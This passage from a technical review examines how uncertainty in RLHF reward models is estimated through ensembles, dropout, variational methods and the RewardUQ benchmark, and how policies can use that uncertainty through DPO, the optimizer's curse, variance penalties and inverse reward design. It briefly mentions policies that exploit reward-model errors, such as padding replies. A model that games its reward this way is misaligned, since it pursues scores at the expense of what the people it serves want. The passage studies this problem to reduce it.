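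Yang and colleagues also combined Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble. They treated the $n$ members as independent, so they calculated the variance of the average reward as the members' average variance divided by $n$. But the members learned from the same comparisons, so under this formula, training more of them would shrink the stated uncertainty towards zero without any new evidence. The formula also leaves out how much the members' predictions disagree.

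### Ensembles of heads, adapters or whole models

An ensemble consists of $K$ reward models with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$. Their average serves as the reward estimate, and their spread serves as the uncertainty:

$$
\bar r=\frac1K\sum_k r_k,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)^2}.
$$

The memory and compute an ensemble needs depend on how much its members share. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten linear heads on one frozen two-billion-parameter model had 20,480 trainable weights in total, and the ensemble took up 9.34 gigabytes, about the same as a single reward model. Ten separate copies would take up more than 90 gigabytes. Adapter ensembles fall in between, since the members share the frozen weights but each reply has to pass through the network once per adapter.

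The ensembles that need the least compute also leave out the most uncertainty, because heads on a frozen model can differ only in how they use its representation. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which adapter ensembles improved best-of-n selection about as much as ensembles of whole models, while last-layer ensembles helped little. They also cite a criticism that the members of ordinary adapter ensembles are too similar, which led other researchers to add a penalty that makes the members differ more.

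With few members, the estimated variance is very uncertain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, its relative error with $K$ members is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. Hahami and colleagues calculate this as 71% for five members, and it is still 32% for twenty.

Some disagreement is also meaningless, because two ensemble members may differ only by a constant. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) checked for this in ten reward models. The median variance of their scores for an accepted response was above 3.81 in every dataset, a standard deviation of about 2. The gaps between their rewards for accepted and rejected responses also varied, which a constant shift cannot explain. But differences in scale could make the gaps vary even if all the models ranked every pair the same way.

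### When the spread resembles a posterior

In one case, an ensemble produces exact posterior samples. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it for linear regression with Gaussian noise. Suppose the data are inputs $a_i$ with measured outputs $b_i$, the noise has variance $\nu^2$, and each weight has a normal prior with variance $s^2$. Each member adds fresh noise $\epsilon_i$ to the outputs, draws a set of weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, and minimises

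$$
\frac{1}{\nu^2}\sum_i\big(b_i+\epsilon_i-\theta\cdot a_i\big)^2+\frac{1}{s^2}\,\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2 .
$$

The noise makes the ensemble members differ as much as the measurements allow, and the random prior draws make them differ on anything the measurements don't determine.

In the earlier example with two features, ten comparisons constrained the sum of the weights but not their difference. The same example shows what happens when one source of randomness is missing. The table gives the standard deviations of the sum and the difference across a large ensemble, for different ways of training its members. Every member starts from weights drawn from the prior.

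| Training | Sum of weights | Difference of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior, for reference | 0.65 | 1.41 |
| No penalty | 0 | 1.41 |
| Penalty pulls weights towards zero | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty pulls weights towards each member's own start | 0.30 | 1.41 |
| The same, with each member's ten verdicts resampled | 0.6 | 1.41 |

Without a penalty, every ensemble member finds the same best-fitting sum of the weights, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about the sum, even though it is estimated from only ten verdicts. The comparisons never change the difference between the weights, so the spread in that difference stays the same as in the random starting weights. Here the starting weights came from the prior, but starting weights ten times closer to zero would give a tenth of the spread from the same evidence. The usual penalty towards zero removes this spread too, so different seeds lead to identical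 models.

An ensemble's spread resembles a posterior when the members' starting points represent a sensible prior, training preserves that variation where the data don't constrain the reward, and each member is trained on a differently perturbed version of the data. If the members differ only in their random seeds, the spread mostly measures how sensitive training is to its starting point and the order of the data.

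In deep networks, training on the same data with different seeds can lead to different solutions, so the spread among ensemble members need not fall to zero. Researchers have disagreed about what the remaining spread represents. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) describes two views, that ensembles succeed by finding several distinct kinds of solution and that they approximate Bayesian predictions. It uses the theory of very wide networks to modify the members so that together they approximate a posterior. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) likewise derives different distributions for ordinary ensembles trained by gradient descent and for Bayesian prediction. Osband and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, in which each member adds the output of a fixed random network, which serves as a prior, to that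 of its trained network. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, this clearly outperformed ensembles without such a prior.

### Dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training, scores each reply under many random selections, and treats the variation in the scores as uncertainty. It needs only one trained model. If the dropout comes just before the last layer, the earlier layers run only once for each reply.

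In the simple case of a linear reward head, we can work out the spread directly. If each of the $d$ values is switched off with probability $p$ and the survivors are scaled up to compensate, the variance is

$$
\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(\theta_j z_j)^2 .
$$

This formula does not include the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as much data with the same fitted weights would give the same variance. If a feature never varied in the training pairs and a penalty holds its weight at zero, dropout adds no variance for that feature, even though the data contain no information about it. The engineer also chooses $p$, so the overall width needs checking against other data. Deeper networks are more complicated, but these problems may help explain why dropout produced such high ratings for idle Atari policies in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

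### Variational inference and AVA

Variational methods estimate uncertainty as part of training. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over adapters in models with up to 14 billion parameters, or 30 billion in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It improved the models' probabilities on reasoning and mathematics tasks but left RLHF to future work. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead infers a distribution over rewards from a few examples in the prompt.

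*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), which adapts Chan and van der Schaar's AVRIL to text. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two finished replies, whereas AVA learns from each reply separately. It also gives a reward to every intermediate step, on the grounds that people can often point to the part of a text that influenced their judgement.

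The network reads a reply $y$ one token at a time. At step $t$, one output layer gives the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of a Gaussian reward distribution $q_t$. Another gives the action values $Q$, one for each possible next token. For a demonstration, training maximises

$$
\sum_t\Big[\log B(y_{t+1}\mid y_{1:t})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p)+\eta\log q_t(\delta_t)\Big],
$$

$$
\delta_t=Q(y_{1:t},y_{t+1})-\gamma\,Q(y_{1:t+1},y_{t+2}).
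$$

The policy $B$ makes high-value tokens exponentially more likely, so the first term trains it to imitate the demonstration. The second term keeps the rewards near the prior $p$. The action values imply a reward $\delta_t$ for each step, and the third term, with weight $\eta$, fits the reward distribution to this value. For preference data, AVA also makes rejected replies less probable and adds a term that favours a higher final-token reward for the chosen reply.

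Cai and colleagues trained small reward models on three preference datasets and measured how often the models ranked the chosen reply above the rejected one. The Preference Transformer in the table is an earlier method that also gives rewards to intermediate steps.

| Training method | Harmless, GPT-2 | Harmless, BART | Helpful, GPT-2 | Helpful, BART | Summaries, GPT-2 | Summaries, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
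| Bradley-Terry | 70.0% | 69.0% | 69.4% | 67.6% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Preference Transformer | 70.3% | 71.3% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 59.3% | 56.9% |
| AVA, both replies | 70.3% | 72.3% | 72.4% | 74.8% | 61.8% | 64.3% |
| AVA, chosen replies only | 70.5% | 70.4% | 69.8% | 69.2% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

AVA with both replies did at least as well as the other two methods throughout, though the difference was negligible on harmlessness with GPT-2. The last row is more surprising, because it suggests that a reward model can match Bradley-Terry without training on rejected replies. That result needs checking, because five of its six figures match, to two decimal places, those of another variant that did use rejected replies in training, according to the paper. Two other variants in the table also share five of their six figures.

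These accuracies are also weak evidence about the posterior. AVA's objective counts the prior again at every token of every reply, whereas Bayes' rule counts it once, however much data there is. Repeating a demonstration a thousand times would therefore multiply all the terms equally and leave the best $\sigma_t$ unchanged, while a posterior would narrow. AVA also keeps AVRIL's single estimate of the action values, which Bajgar and colleagues blamed for AVRIL's overconfidence. The data also don't determine how a reply's reward divides among its tokens, since potential shaping can move it from one step to another. Cai and colleagues used only the mean reward in reinforcement learning, so the standard deviations had no effect on the policy.

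Some reward models output a mean and a variance, with the variance representing noise in people's judgements, which is aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. More comparisons would make that variance more accurate without making it smaller.

### An early test against known errors

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members indicates where its predictions are wrong. They needed to know the correct probability for each comparison, so they trained one model on a full dataset of human judgements about summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a smaller set of comparisons labelled by this model. Every member began as a copy of the same pre-trained language model with a new random final layer. They fine-tuned each member's whole network on a random half of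 the comparisons, with double weight on each.

The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies. But the spread of their members' predictions was only weakly correlated with the size of the error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even in the larger ensembles the spread accounted for only about 13% of the variation. Using the spread to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random.

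Too few members can't be the whole explanation. The relative error of the variance estimate falls from 100% with three members to 22% with 42, yet the correlation remained weak. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pre-trained model. Fine-tuning works with little data precisely because it stays close to that model, and this closeness leaves little room for disagreement. They didn't test the explanation by pre-training several models. They suggested that thousands of members might be enough, or a hypermodel, a network that generates the weights of many members from random noise. (Epistemic neural networks pursue a similar idea.)

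According to Yang and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of separately pre-trained reward models in 2023 and found that policies could still exploit all the members at once. Making the members more diverse doesn't help with an error they all learn from the same preference data.

### RewardUQ

By 2026, researchers had many more ways to estimate reward uncertainty, but most papers tried only one. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared four under the same conditions:

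- an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight rank-16 adapters
- dropout with 20 random selections, in a model trained by direct preference optimisation, where the reward comes from the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's
- a Bayesian linear head on a frozen language model.

Training for the head and adapter ensembles penalised each member's weights for moving away from their own random starting values, as in the fourth row of the table of weights above. Another penalty kept rewards centred near zero, so that arbitrary constants added to the rewards would not inflate the spread.

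The researchers started from Qwen3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models that their developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods needed more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

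They chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, a collection with about 62,000 training comparisons, and tested the results on RewardBench, whose pairs cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They also trained on two other collections, of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

Each method gave every reply an interval around its estimated reward. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals for the two replies did not overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

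$$
\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.
$$

It rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in incorrect ones, but it also depends on accuracy, as three invented reward models show.

| Correct | Incorrect | Confident and correct | Confident and incorrect | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0.62 |

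The first model, whose confidence is informative, scores higher than an equally accurate model that is confident about everything. But the third model, which is also confident about everything, scores highest because it is right more often.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better starting from Skywork than from Qwen3. Starting from Qwen3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the representation during training. Larger models brought diminishing gains in the score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

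Skywork's advantage is useful for building reward models, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better estimates of uncertainty. Skywork models ranked more pairs correctly, which raises the score by itself. The linear head also treats what Skywork learned from its 26 million comparisons as certain, so the head's variance reflects only the uncertainty that remains after fitting the later, much smaller dataset.

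The posterior for the linear head in these experiments also did not exactly match the formula above, because the researchers followed earlier work and left the factor $\sigma(g_i)(1-\sigma(g_i))$ out of $H$ to save computation. This factor is never more than ¼, so leaving it out makes every comparison count at least four times as much as it should. In the example with ten verdicts, the standard deviation would fall from 0.97 to 0.46 for the moderately good, moderately long reply, but only from 2.33 to 2.17 for the very long reply. The less familiar reply still has the larger variance, so the approximation may be good enough for ranking replies by uncertainty, but it makes the variances too small wherever data are plentiful.

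The researchers then set the interval width separately for each method, at half a standard deviation either side of the estimate for the linear head and two for the head ensemble and dropout. Different widths would have produced different numbers of confident predictions. The overlap test also ignores the correlation between the two rewards. With the standard deviations of 1 and correlation of 0.9 from earlier, a reward gap of 2 is more than four of the gap's own standard deviations from zero, but intervals extending two standard deviations either side of each reward would overlap.

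The four methods did not differ clearly in calibration. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the average error was below 0.1 for every method's predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for its upper and lower bounds. The low error for the bounds is weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears. It counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so bounds of 0% and 100% would always have an error of zero.

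*RewardUQ* did not test the methods in reinforcement learning, where training pushes the policy toward replies that the reward model overrates. It also did not repeat Gleave and Irving's comparison with known probabilities. Reward models have become more accurate since 2022, and a single forward pass now gives an uncertainty estimate that once required an ensemble. But these results do not show whether the correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error has risen above 0.36.

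## What should a policy maximise when its reward is uncertain?

A posterior gives each reply an average reward and a measure of uncertainty, but training needs one number to maximise. If the posterior is correct and only average results matter, that number should be the posterior mean. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is justified only if one of those conditions fails.

### The best policy for a known reward

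The formula used earlier to fit rewards to demonstrations gives the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective for a known reward:

$$
\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.
$$

The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, takes one line of algebra. For a single prompt, writing out the KL divergence gives

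$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})
=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}
=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).
$$

Only the last term depends on the policy $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when its two policies match and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi_r$. For example, if two equally likely replies score 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$, the best policy has an expected reward of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.11. The difference is 0.62, which equals $\log Z$.

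Developers cannot simply compute $\pi_r$, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. Reinforcement learning searches for it by trial and error.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy is optimal:

$$
r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).
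$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$, the usual reward-model loss becomes

$$
L(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).
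$$

Minimising this loss trains the policy without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that the change of variables can represent every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that comparisons cannot determine. In their experiments, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on summarisation, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment.

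Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one. The implied reward gap is $0.1\times\log 4\approx0.14$, which gives only a 53% probability that annotators will prefer the chosen reply. For that probability to reach 88%, training would have to increase the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

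DPO produces one policy, which implies one best-fitting reward. It has no separate step where a developer could average over rewards or penalise uncertain ones, so doing either requires training several policies or estimating a posterior over the policy's weights.

### A posterior over rewards and a posterior over responses

The formula for $\pi_r$ looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that Bayesian inference is the best way to understand RLHF's reinforcement-learning step. Fan (2026) calls $\pi_r$ a "Gibbs posterior" in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. In both papers, the posterior is a distribution over replies for a fixed reward, which is easy to confuse with a posterior over rewards.

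| | Posterior over rewards | Posterior over responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The reward function | The reply to produce |
| Prior | $p(r)$ | The reference policy |
| Evidence | People's recorded choices | $e^{r/\beta}$, with $r$ taken as known |
| What narrows it | More informative comparisons | A smaller $\beta$ |

A policy's spread over replies doesn't show how well anyone knows the reward. A policy may produce two replies equally often because thousands of comparisons show they are equally good, or because nobody has compared them.

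The response posterior does explain one purpose of the KL penalty, which is to preserve variety. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the top-scoring reply, even if the reward were perfect. They acknowledge that their analysis takes the reward model as given.

Fan also cautions that practical algorithms may not reach the training target that the formula describes. In a small test on Qwen3-4B, PPO and GRPO changed the model in almost exactly the same direction when their samples came from a policy anchored to the reference model. Without the anchor, the cosine similarity between their updates fell from about 1 to between 0.11 and 0.36.

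### Why the posterior mean is enough

Suppose a developer has a posterior over rewards and wants the policy that does best on average. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of the replies' rewards, so averaging over the posterior only replaces each reward with its mean:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p(r\mid D)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\bar r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),
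$$

where $\bar r(x,y)$ is the posterior mean reward. The best policy is $\pi_{\bar r}$, and the width of the posterior plays no further part.

Ramachandran and Amir proved the corresponding theorem for sequential decisions. A fixed policy's value in each state is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it will visit, with weights that depend only on the policy and the environment. Its average value over the posterior is therefore its value under the mean reward, so the best policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected shortfall from the best policy for the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir stated this for every norm, meaning many ways of combining the shortfalls in different states, but their argument works only for adding them up. Other norms depend on which shortfalls occur together, which can't be determined from the mean reward.

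Averaging the rewards is also different from averaging the policies. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable, and one scores reply A 2 points above reply B while the other scores B 1 point above A. With $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, their best policies produce A 88% and 27% of the time, an average of 58%. The mean reward puts A 0.5 points above B, and its best policy produces A 62% of the time. In general, $\pi_{\bar r}$ is the rescaled geometric mean of the separate policies, so a developer with several DPO policies would average their log-probabilities.

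Such a policy is risk-neutral, because it is indifferent between a certain reward and a gamble with the same average. In the earlier example with two features, quality and length, it would rate the moderately good, moderately long reply the same as the very long reply of average quality, and would prefer an even longer reply to either.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest of many estimates seems to favour overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied this problem in business decisions. Its simplest example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, has three alternatives, all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent error of standard deviation 1, and each estimate is right on average. The highest of the three still averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. *Correction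 to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the paper's other simulated figures, but the disappointment still shrinks as the true values move further apart.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use posterior means in place of the raw estimates. Let $y^*$ be the reply with the highest posterior mean. Once the data $D$ are in, $y^*$ is fixed, so its expected true reward given the data is

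$$
\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y^*)\mid D\,]=\bar r(x,y^*),
$$

exactly the value that the developer used to choose it. This holds for any number of candidates.

For example, suppose replies' true rewards have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reward model adds independent error with the same distribution. The correct posterior mean is half the raw score. If the developer wrongly thinks true rewards have a standard deviation of 3, the estimate is 90% of the raw score. The table gives the averages for the winner of best-of-n sampling.

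| Replies, $n$ | Raw score | Estimate, prior too wide | Correct posterior mean | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 4.90 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

All the errors here are equally large, so every method picks the same reply and only the expectations differ. When some scores are less reliable than others, using the posterior mean also changes the choice. A reply with a raw score of 4 and an error standard deviation of 3 has a posterior mean of 0.4, while a reply with a raw score of 2 and an error standard deviation of 1 has a posterior mean of 1. A correct posterior mean already includes a discount for unreliable scores, so subtracting a further penalty would lower the average true reward.

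This protection depends on the prior. With the wide prior in the table, the disappointment grows from about 0.5 with three replies to 2.2 with 10,000, so the same mistake does more harm with more search. According to the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did an overlapping article published a year later. Such an analysis can estimate the spread of the true values from the alternatives themselves. This corrects a prior of the wrong width, but not a reward model that makes the same error on many replies.

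### Two reasons for a penalty

One reason to penalise uncertainty is risk aversion. A developer might refuse a policy that is equally likely to be very good or very bad, even if its average is acceptable. The argument is stronger for uncertainty about the reward than for random lapses in individual replies, because the same reward function applies to every conversation. Random lapses average out over a million replies, but a policy that has learned to pad its replies when people dislike padding will repeat the mistake in all of them.

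It is less clear how much risk aversion is appropriate on a scale fitted to comparisons. In economics, a utility scale already reflects a person's attitude to gambles, so a further penalty for risk would count that attitude twice. The Bradley-Terry scale measures how consistently annotators choose one reply over another. If they prefer a correct drug dose to a fatal one 99% of the time, and a readable layout to an unreadable one 99% of the time, the model assigns both pairs a reward gap of 4.6. A penalty calculated from these rewards would therefore treat the two mistakes as equally serious.

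The other reason for a penalty is that the posterior itself may be unreliable, because the approximations available for language models leave out several sources of error. The penalty then serves as a safety margin, which is worth having if the approximate variance is at least larger where the reward model's errors are larger. It does not protect against errors that the variance misses.

### From exponential utility to a variance penalty

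Both reasons can lead to the same formula. Suppose a reply's reward has a normal posterior with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $u$, and the developer values a reward of $r$ at $U(r)=-e^{-\lambda r}$. Each additional unit of reward then adds less value than the one before, and a larger $\lambda$ means more risk aversion. To find the average of $e^{-\lambda r}$, complete the square in the exponent:

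$$
-\lambda r-\frac{(r-\bar r)^2}{2u^2}=-\frac{(r-\bar r+\lambda u^2)^2}{2u^2}-\lambda\bar r+\frac{\lambda^2u^2}{2}.
$$

The first term on the right is another normal curve, which integrates to the same constant as the original, so

$$
\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda r}]=e^{-\lambda\bar r+\lambda^2u^2/2}.
$$

A certain reward of $c$ gives the same utility if $e^{-\lambda c}$ equals this average, which means

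$$
c=\bar r-\frac{\lambda}{2}u^2 .
$$

This is the mean minus a variance penalty. Training on it gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\big((\bar r-\lambda u^2/2)/\beta\big)$. If the posterior is not normal, the formula is an approximation that works best when $\lambda$ is small.

The algebra that produced $\pi_r$ also connects this formula to distrust. Let $p$ be the posterior for a reply's reward and $q$ any other distribution. Then

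$$
-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{-\lambda r}]=\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[r]+\frac1\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.
$$

The left side is the certain reward $c$. The right side describes someone who is risk-neutral but suspects that the posterior is wrong, and so considers the worst alternative to it, with a penalty for implausible ones. When the posterior is normal, the worst alternative has the same variance and a mean lower by $\lambda u^2$. A risk-averse developer who trusts the posterior and a risk-neutral one who doesn't can therefore train the same policy, but the first would set $\lambda$ by how bad a poor outcome is, and the second by how wrong past posteriors have been.

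### Comparing the penalties

Many methods subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward, giving $\bar r-ku$. For a normal posterior, this is the same as using a low percentile. Others use the lowest score in an ensemble. Optimistic methods add the uncertainty instead, which makes sense when annotators will see the policy's replies and can correct mistaken scores. The next table applies these rules to the two-feature example, where an average reply scores zero. The penalties are one standard deviation, half the variance ($\lambda=1$), and the average minimum of five independent posterior samples.

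| Reply (quality, length) | Mean | Minus one s.d. | Minus half the variance | Worst of five | Plus one s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.62 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.49 | 2.59 |
| (0, 3) | 1.62 | −0.71 | −1.10 | −1.09 | 3.95 |
| (0, 4) | 2.16 | −0.95 | −2.68 | −1.46 | 5.27 |

The balanced reply scores highest under all three penalties, and the padded ones score below an average reply. Under optimism, the most padded reply scores highest. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce the first two replies and $\beta=1$, the penalty of one standard deviation raises the balanced reply's share of their combined probability from 50% to 80%.

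The rules differ more as padding increases. A reply of average quality and length $\ell$ has a mean reward of $0.54\ell$ and a standard deviation of $0.78\ell$. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves $-0.24\ell$, so any padding lowers the score. Subtracting only half gives $+0.15\ell$, so more padding always raises it. The variance grows as $\ell^2$, so a variance penalty always limits padding. With $\lambda=1$, the best length is about 0.9.

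However, the effect of a variance penalty depends on the unit of reward. If all the rewards double, the mean and standard deviation double, but the variance quadruples. A value of $\lambda$ that works for one dataset may therefore not work for another, as with $\beta$.

The worst-of-ensemble rule has no coefficient to set, but it becomes more pessimistic as members are added. For independent posterior samples, the average minimum is 1.2 standard deviations below the mean with five members and 1.9 below with twenty. If one reward model happens to score every reply five points lower than the others do, it will usually provide the minimum, and the ensemble will behave almost like that model alone.

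### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied worst-case planning to rewards that people write by hand. They treated the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If $\tilde w$ are the written weights and $w$ the true ones, they assumed that

$$
P(\tilde w\mid w)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\cdot\phi(\tau)\mid \tau\text{ from a robot that uses }\tilde w\text{ in training}\,\big]\Big).
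$$

A designer is thus more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment, and $\kappa$ measures the designer's skill. One approximation runs the robot with the written reward, treats the resulting behaviour as if it came from $\kappa$ expert demonstrations, and applies maximum-entropy IRL.

Their test, Lavaland, was a grid on which a robot had to reach a target. The training maps contained dirt and grass but no lava, and the designer's reward did not mention lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior for that weight stayed as wide as the prior.

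Suppose three posterior samples give a lava square rewards of −10, 0 and 10, and each step costs 1. A direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava square, and a detour takes seven steps. The direct route's average total is −5, against −7 for the detour, so a risk-neutral robot crosses the lava. In the worst case the direct route scores −15, so a cautious robot takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the route with the best worst case across samples:

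$$
\tau^*=\arg\max_\tau\;\min_{w_i}\;w_i\cdot\phi(\tau).
$$

Robots that planned this way reliably avoided lava when the features identified each terrain. They also did well with only 50 noisy measurements per square, but less well when their features came from a classifier that had not been trained on lava. Taking the worst weights separately at each step is more cautious than taking them once for the whole route, and it was substantially more robust. The researchers suggest this is because a single sample then needs to give a low reward to only one terrain at a time.

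*Inverse Reward Design* also notes that this caution has a drawback: the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. The paper suggests that asking the designer about the unfamiliar terrain would probably be a better use of the posterior.

### The reference point

A cautious planner needs a reference point for measuring uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with two actions. If the second action's features are all zero, its reward is zero under every sampled reward function, so the worst-case rule selects it unless the first action is better under all of them. Relabelling the features so that the first action has the zeros reverses the advantage. The zero point is usually arbitrary, yet it can change a cautious planner's choice, though not a risk-neutral planner's.

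For language models, the same difficulty comes from the constant $c(x)$ that comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose this constant adds a shared uncertainty of standard deviation 10 to the reward of every reply to a prompt. The first two replies in the table above would have standard deviations of 10.05 and 10.27, so a penalty of one standard deviation would separate them by 0.22 points instead of 1.36. Measuring each reply's reward relative to a reference reply to the same prompt removes the shared uncertainty.

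The choice of reference reply also affects which replies seem safe. In the two-feature example, the reference was an average reply. If the very long reply is the reference instead, its relative reward is zero with no uncertainty. The balanced reply's relative reward also has a mean of zero, but its standard deviation is 2.12, so a penalty of one standard deviation now favours the very long reply. A developer who measures uncertainty relative to a verbose model's usual output would therefore help keep the model verbose.

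Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines and got the best results with the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, but they expected the best choice to vary between problems. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), lists comparison with baseline features as an alternative to maximising the worst-case reward, but the example with two actions shows that worst-case planning needs a baseline too.

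### Pessimism when the data cover only some replies

Suppose reply A beat reply B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and reply C beat B in the only comparison anyone made. The maximum likelihood estimate puts A's reward 0.4 above B's and C's infinitely far above B's, so a policy that maximises it chooses C. With a standard normal prior on each gap, the posterior means for A and C are both about 0.4, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.9. A and C are then nearly tied if the policy maximises the posterior mean, but A wins if one standard deviation is subtracted from each mean.

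Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a general result of this kind. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their pessimistic policy maximises

$$
\hat J(\pi)=\hat w\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\big\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|_2 ,
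$$

where $\hat w$ are the maximum-likelihood weights, $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature list of the policy's replies, and $v$ is a reference feature list, for which they suggest the commonest one in the data. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ records how much the training pairs differ in each direction, so the penalty is large for directions that the comparisons rarely tested. The coefficient $f$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons. (In practice $\Sigma_D$ may need a small addition to make it invertible.)

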